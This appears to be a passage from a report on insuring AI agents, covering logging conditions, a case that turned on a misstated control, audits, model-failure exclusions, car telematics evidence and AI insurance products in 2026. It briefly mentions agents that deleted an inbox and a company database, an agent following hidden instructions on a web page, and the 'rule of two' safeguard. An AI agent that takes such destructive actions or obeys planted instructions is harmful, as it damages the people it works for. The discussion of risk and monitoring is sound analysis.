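| Data given at application | The retailer states that it logs every refund | Little changes, provided the statement was true when the retailer made it |
| Usage measured for a final bill | 25 cents for each run | The insurer estimates the 830 missing runs, worth $208 in premium, and handles the claim as usual |
| Discount for sharing | 10% off a $340,000 premium in return for monthly totals | At worst, the retailer loses the $34,000 discount |
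| Condition that logging stays on | The policy pays only if software was recording the agent's tool calls | The insurer may refuse the whole $39,500 |
| Live feed with a right to demand changes | The insurer sees each refund and can tell the retailer to lower its approval limit | The result depends on what the contract requires during an outage, such as stopping the agent |

When the insurer uses telemetry only to set the price, an outage barely affects the claim, although the retailer still has to prove its loss. The bank statement and order record are enough to show that $50,000 left the account instead of $500, but not why, which matters if the policy excludes some causes.

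A logging condition is much riskier for the retailer. If the trace store is down for six hours a month and incidents happen at random times, about 0.8% of them fall in an outage. With six serious incidents a year, each worth $40,000 after the deductible, the retailer should expect to lose about $2,000 a year in refused claims. But if one serious incident in ten coincides with an outage, because a faulty release broke both the agent and its telemetry, the expected loss rises to $24,000 a year.

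Some courts would ask whether the missing logs had anything to do with the loss, and others might not, so settling the point in the contract would be safer. A reasonable clause might allow gaps of up to 24 hours, require the retailer to report longer ones, and accept the payment company's ledger in place of lost traces.

With a live feed, the parties also need to agree on what the insurer must do with the data. Suppose the feed shows on Monday that the agent has stopped checking for earlier refunds, the insurer does nothing, and on Friday the agent refunds 300 customers twice. The retailer could argue that the insurer knew of the danger and accepted it. The insurer would therefore want a clause stating that its silence is not approval, and the retailer would want a fixed period to make any change the insurer demands. The retailer should also keep its cover if the insurer's server goes down.

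### When an application misstates a control

One company has lost its cyber cover over a statement in its application. International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, told the insurer Travelers in March 2022 that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The policy began in April, and ransomware hit the company in May. Travelers then asked a federal court to rescind the policy, which would cancel it as if it had never existed. Travelers said it would not have issued the policy had it known the truth, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022).

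The court never ruled on the disputed facts. In August the two companies jointly asked it to rescind the policy and agreed that ICS would have no cover for past, present or future claims (Insurance Journal, 2022). The case shows that a policyholder can lose all cover under a policy, but it doesn't establish how accurate a policyholder's answers must be.

The application was ambiguous. ICS answered yes when asked whether it "requires multi-factor authentication for administrative or privileged access", and Travelers took this to mean that multi-factor authentication protected the company's servers. According to *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*, a commentary by the law firm Taft, Travelers might have difficulty winning the argument in court.

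A question about agents could be just as unclear. If an insurer asked whether the retailer logs all of its agent's actions, the retailer could truthfully say yes while using OpenTelemetry's default settings, which leave out the amount of each refund. It would be better to ask whether the log contains the tool used, the amount, the order number and the version of the instructions.

Underwriters may also be too trusting. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five reported having a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, so their results are only loosely comparable.

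Trout and colleagues suggest that underwriters ask who manages AI risk and whether those people know basic safeguards such as the "rule of two". Under this rule, an agent should do at most two of three things: read material from untrusted sources, access private data, and communicate externally or make significant changes. The refund agent does all three, since it reads customers' messages, looks up their accounts and sends money. An underwriter could learn this from an honest application before looking at any logs.

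### From frequent audits to data from providers

Trout and colleagues expect insurance for AI agents to develop in two stages. In the first, auditors check each policyholder against a standard written for agents. They thoroughly audit technical safeguards, working practices and legal policies at the start, then repeat the full audit every year. Testers rerun performance evaluations and red teaming more often, perhaps every quarter. If an audit finds faults, the policyholder has a set period to fix them before a second round of auditing. Policyholders that don't fix them may face a higher premium or lose the policy at renewal.

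This is slow and expensive, but insurers should learn from it which safeguards prevent losses and which tests predict claims. AIUC, the lead author's company, has a commercial interest in this stage because it publishes AIUC-1, a standard with quarterly tests and revisions.

In the second stage, insurers would get much of their information from cloud companies and model providers, which already hold it. Cyber insurers have similarly moved to automated scans that assess a company's security from outside in minutes, and some get data from cloud providers. This made policies for smaller companies cheaper to write, but insurers still manually review large companies with complicated risks. The table lists the data that Trout and colleagues want, with examples of what insurers might learn from each item about the refund agent.

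| Data wanted | What an insurer might learn |
|---|---|
| Model versions in use | Whether last year's record describes the current agent |
| Tool calls, their order, and how many have serious effects | Whether the agent pays before checking for earlier refunds |
| Whether human approval steps operate as designed | Whether large refunds reach a supervisor |
| API use, rate limits, and how often the customer reaches them | Whether the agent is handling more work or is stuck in a loop |
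| Whether the provider's content filter is on | Whether somebody has switched off a safeguard |
| How often the provider blocks requests | Whether attacks have increased |
| How often the customer replaces its access keys | Whether an old, forgotten key still works |
| Structure of the standing instructions | Whether the refund rules are separate from customers' text |
| Ratio of tokens read to tokens written | Whether the agent has started a different kind of work |
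| General subjects of the output | Whether the agent now gives financial advice |

Most of these items indicate how carefully a company runs its agent or whether the agent has changed. Only the details of the tool call would reveal the $50,000 refund. A model provider may be unable to join separate requests into one run, and the approval step is in the retailer's own software. The retailer would have to supply records of approvals, payments and complaints itself.

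### Why a model-failure exclusion depends on logs

Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses caused by the underlying model. This exclusion is easy to write, but without good logs it only moves the uncertainty from the contract to the claim, when the insurer has to determine whether the model caused the loss.

Suppose the retailer claims its $39,500 and the insurer replies that the model misplaced the decimal point. An adjuster can test this by replaying the incident 1,000 times with the retailer's tool and 1,000 times with a simple test tool whose documentation clearly states the unit. If the agent sends $50,000 in 40 replays with the retailer's tool but only two with the test tool, the retailer's tool was probably the main cause and the insurer should pay. If it still sends $50,000 in 38 replays with the test tool, the model is the more likely cause and the exclusion may apply.

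The replays require the customer's message, the instructions and tool documentation in force that day, and the exact model version and settings. A trace without content contains almost none of this. If the provider has withdrawn the model version by the time the claim arrives, nobody can run the replays.

An adjuster might also need to check other possible causes. Trout and colleagues mention inaccurate data used to adapt the model, documents the agent retrieved, and instructions that put the model under inappropriate pressure. The evidence may be outside the retailer's systems. For example, if an agent followed hidden instructions on a web page, the page may have changed since.

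Missing logs can hurt either the policyholder or the insurer. A policyholder generally has to prove that the policy covers its loss, while an insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. If nobody can tell whether the model or the tool caused the bad refund, the insurer may have to pay for a loss it meant to exclude. But if the policy covers only "errors by the agent" and the retailer can't show that the agent, rather than an employee, sent the money, the retailer may get nothing.

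James Li, an actuary at the insurer Amerisure, thinks agents are difficult to underwrite mainly because their audit trails are thin and their behaviour is unpredictable. One of his examples is an agent called OpenClaw that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta. Reconstructing what the agent had done and why was not straightforward.

Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough for a full investigation, but want the data to be available for those that are. They also want insurers to help stop incidents in progress. Cyber insurers already offer a hotline and a panel of lawyers and investigators. If an agent is still overpaying customers, the policyholder also needs an engineer who can isolate it or restore an earlier version. The engineer should first save a copy of the faulty setup, or the repair may destroy the evidence for the claim.

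### What cyber insurers' results show

A loss ratio is the amount an insurer spends on claims divided by the premiums it earns. Trout and colleagues compare the loss ratios of the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups, using regulators' data for 2018 to 2024. The best-performing quarter of insurers consistently had loss ratios more than 20% below the market's, and 29% below on average. In 2020, as ransomware attacks surged, the gap between the best and worst quarters of insurers widened from 53 percentage points to 74. Trout and colleagues attribute much of this to better selection of customers, required safeguards and continuing help with security.

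This is weak evidence for monitoring itself. The researchers defined the best quarter by its low loss ratios, so it would look better than the rest even if luck were the only difference. An insurer can also lower its ratio by charging more. If two insurers each pay $30 million in claims, but one collects $60 million in premiums and the other $100 million, their ratios are 50% and 30%, even though neither prevented more losses than the other. An insurer that accepts only careful companies will also have fewer claims, whether or not it monitors them.

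Trout and colleagues argue that pricing alone can't explain such large differences. They also cite a German survey in which cyber losses at insured businesses rose by around 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. But businesses that buy cyber insurance may have been more careful to begin with. Scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurers reduce harm, partly because criminals may prefer victims whose insurers can pay. A fair test would require an insurer to introduce monitoring for a random half of similar customers and compare their claims with those of the other half.

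### Safer driving and safer drivers

Car insurance provides better evidence because some insurers have tracked individual drivers. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a voluntary programme at a large US insurer, using data on more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. New customers could plug a device into their car for up to six months. It recorded mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking, and beeped at risky driving. The insurer gave drivers with good scores a discount at renewal and could add a surcharge for those with bad scores.

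Lower claims among monitored drivers could mean that monitoring makes people drive more carefully, or that careful people are more willing to accept it. To separate these explanations, the researchers compared the same drivers' claims during and after monitoring, and used drivers without a device to account for other changes over time. After adjusting for how long the device was in use, they found that drivers had about 30% fewer claims while monitored.

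This effect explained 64% of the difference in claims between the two groups during the first six months, and safer drivers opting in explained the rest. The monitoring scores also helped the insurer predict later claims. Drivers who scored one standard deviation worse than average had 29% more claims in the next period, after the device was removed.

These proportions affect how much an insurer could save by making telemetry compulsory. Suppose retailers that share their data each cost an insurer $140,000 a year less than those that don't. If the car proportions applied, about $90,000 of the gap would come from retailers taking more care once monitored, and $50,000 from already careful retailers volunteering. A discount for volunteers could reflect the whole $140,000. Requiring telemetry from the other retailers could save at most $90,000 a year on each, and probably less, because companies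 that refused to volunteer may be less able to improve.

*Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2017) analysed daily driving data from customers of another programme at a major US insurer. Hard braking fell by an average of 21% over six months, but mileage did not fall. Participants received permanent discounts averaging 12%, and the insurer never raised anyone's rate for joining. Drivers improved more in states with higher premiums, which suggests that money mattered as well as feedback.

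The insurer could track only people who enrolled, so the study has no braking data for other drivers or from before enrolment. Hard braking is also not the same as a crash. *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking* (2019), the published version, appropriately says only that economic incentives "correlate" with greater improvement.

Neither programme provides much evidence of how far claims from AI agents would fall. A driver can respond to a beep by slowing down, but at the retailer the response would come from the managers who set approval limits and choose when to update the model. The car results do suggest that monitoring should continue, because Jin and Vasserman's drivers had more claims once the device was gone. A retailer might likewise relax its controls after a three-month trial.

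### What insurers sell in late 2026

A business may not get a clear answer about whether its policies cover its AI agents. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced a generative AI exclusion that insurers can choose to add to general liability policies, according to the law firm Fenwick. Trout and colleagues report that W.R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own AI exclusions, and that US regulators had approved more than 80% of such forms.

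The standard form defines generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses. That definition would probably include the refund agent, even though its most expensive mistakes are payments rather than text. The exclusion would not affect the $50,000 refund, because general liability insurance covers harm to other people and the retailer lost its own money.

Insurers' interest in excluding AI was growing by July (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). In September, most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI, and a think-tank warned brokers not to assume that they covered it (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). In October, the head of the broker Marsh said that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies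 Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects the new exclusions to lead to disputes over coverage.

Some insurers have instead added AI cover to existing policies. Zhu's example is AXA XL, which added generative AI to its cyber policy. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* warns that $5 million of cyber cover might include only $500,000 for AI. It also notes that cyber policies are usually written for attacks by an intruder. Such a policy might not have paid when PocketOS's coding agent deleted the company's database, because the agent used a valid access token and nobody had broken in.

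Several companies have announced separate policies for agents:

- Cowbell announced a policy in November for US businesses whose agents act on their behalf (Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026)).
- Klaimee, founded in 2026, scores agents and then insures them. It says that its cover applies when an agent acts on its own (Coverager's *Klaimee raises $5.5 million*).
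- Testudo, a startup with backing from Lloyd's, offers cover for AI risks and helps companies reduce them (Ross, 2026).
- AIUC, which launched in July 2025, links its terms to the results of its audits (InsurTech Analyst's *InsurTech startup AIUC launches with $15m seed funding*). An interview summary, TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), describes a policy for the voice company ElevenLabs that covers data leaks and financial losses from false output.

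Trout and colleagues put the limits on separate AI policies at up to $50 million. That would be ample for the retailer but far too little for the largest companies.

Harbor, a San Francisco startup, has announced the insurance product that comes closest to using a live telemetry feed. Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) reports that Harbor's software checks an agent's decisions against the customer's rules and blocks those that break them. The software measures the risk again whenever the model, tools or data change, and Harbor insures the remaining risk. The announcement doesn't quote a contract, so it is unclear whether a customer would lose cover if the software stopped working, or whether a new measurement would change the premium.

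It is therefore unclear whether any insurer sells a policy whose wording ties cover or price to live telemetry. In *Why continuous monitoring will define AI insurance* (August 2026), the law firm Browne Jacobson still described this as a possibility. It said insurers may come to treat monitoring as they treat multi-factor authentication, and offer companies without it worse terms or none. A retailer considering one of the new policies should ask for the full wording and check it for conditions about logs, which a sales page may leave out.

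### Objections to sharing the data

A company that looks harder for incidents will report more of them. Suppose two retailers each have six serious incidents a year, but one finds five and the other finds two. If the insurer charges $50,000 for each reported incident, the more careful retailer pays $250,000 and the other pays $100,000. The insurer can correct for this by planting known errors in test copies of both systems and measuring the share that each retailer's monitoring catches. If the first catches 83% and the second 33%, dividing each retailer's reported incidents by its catch rate gives an estimate of about six for both.

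That correction doesn't fully answer the objection, because a retailer can't claim for an overpayment it hasn't noticed, so the careful retailer may actually cost the insurer more. But it also finds faults sooner, while the bank can still recover some of the money, and its customers may sue less often. Until insurers have the claims data to weigh these effects, they could use telemetry only to lower premiums, like the programme Soleymanian and colleagues studied.

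Companies also fear that their logs will help someone sue them. If the agent disclosed a customer's card details, the customer could ask a court for the logs, which might show that staff had ignored three similar warnings. According to Trout and colleagues, the same fear has led companies with cyber insurance to hide investigators' findings. Insurers could also use the logs against them. Browne Jacobson expects disputes over gaps in logging, slow responses to alerts and "known issues" that a policyholder's telemetry had revealed.

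Logs can also help the retailer, for example by proving that a supervisor approved $500, not $50,000. If the insurer received the same warnings through a live feed, it would also struggle to argue that the retailer had hidden them. The contract can limit how the insurer uses the data. In the programme Jin and Vasserman studied, the insurer did not use monitoring data to handle claims. But a contract can't stop a court from ordering disclosure to someone else, so only a change in the law could fully remove that fear.

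People whose data appears in the logs may object too. In *Exploring the Resistance to Data Technology*, Ben-Shahar (2023) argues that resistance to tracking in car insurance does great social harm because the technology saves lives. Many drivers dislike being tracked even though they agree to share their own data, and Jin and Vasserman estimate that monitoring costs the average driver the equivalent of $93. The retailer's customers, by contrast, have made no agreement with its insurer and get no discount.

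Most pricing doesn't require customers' data. Monthly counts of runs, refunds, approvals and incidents would be enough for a final bill or a discount. The retailer could keep the conversations and give an independent investigator access to the relevant ones after a large claim. A live feed of complete traces is much harder to justify, since it would give a second company a copy of every customer's messages to catch a few bad refunds.

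Once a measurement affects the premium, companies have a reason to manipulate it. If the insurer charges for each payment the agent makes, the retailer could combine ten refunds into one batch. If it charges for blocked requests, the retailer could switch off the filter. Companies can also stop monitoring when the results look bad. Of the drivers who began monitoring in Jin and Vasserman's study, 27% didn't finish, and nearly all of them dropped out during a two-month grace period in which the insurer told them their likely discount.

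The car insurer made its score harder to game by not revealing exactly how driving affected the discount. A business paying $340,000 a year would probably insist on knowing how its discount was calculated. Its insurer can instead choose measures that it can check against outside records, such as the payment company's refund total, and fix the reporting period before anyone sees the results.

Data from model providers raise a conflict of interest, because a provider might have to supply the evidence that its own model was at fault. An insurer that pays the retailer may try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, so the provider has a reason to blame the retailer's tools. If the policy excludes model failures, the retailer also benefits from that explanation, because its claim could still be covered. Only the insurer would then gain from blaming the model, and it might hesitate to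 accuse a company whose data it needs to price thousands of other policies.

The retailer can reduce its dependence on the provider by keeping its own copy of every request and response. A digital signature from the provider on each response would prove that neither side had altered it later. An independent laboratory could then replay the conversation if the provider kept old model versions available for as long as customers can bring claims.
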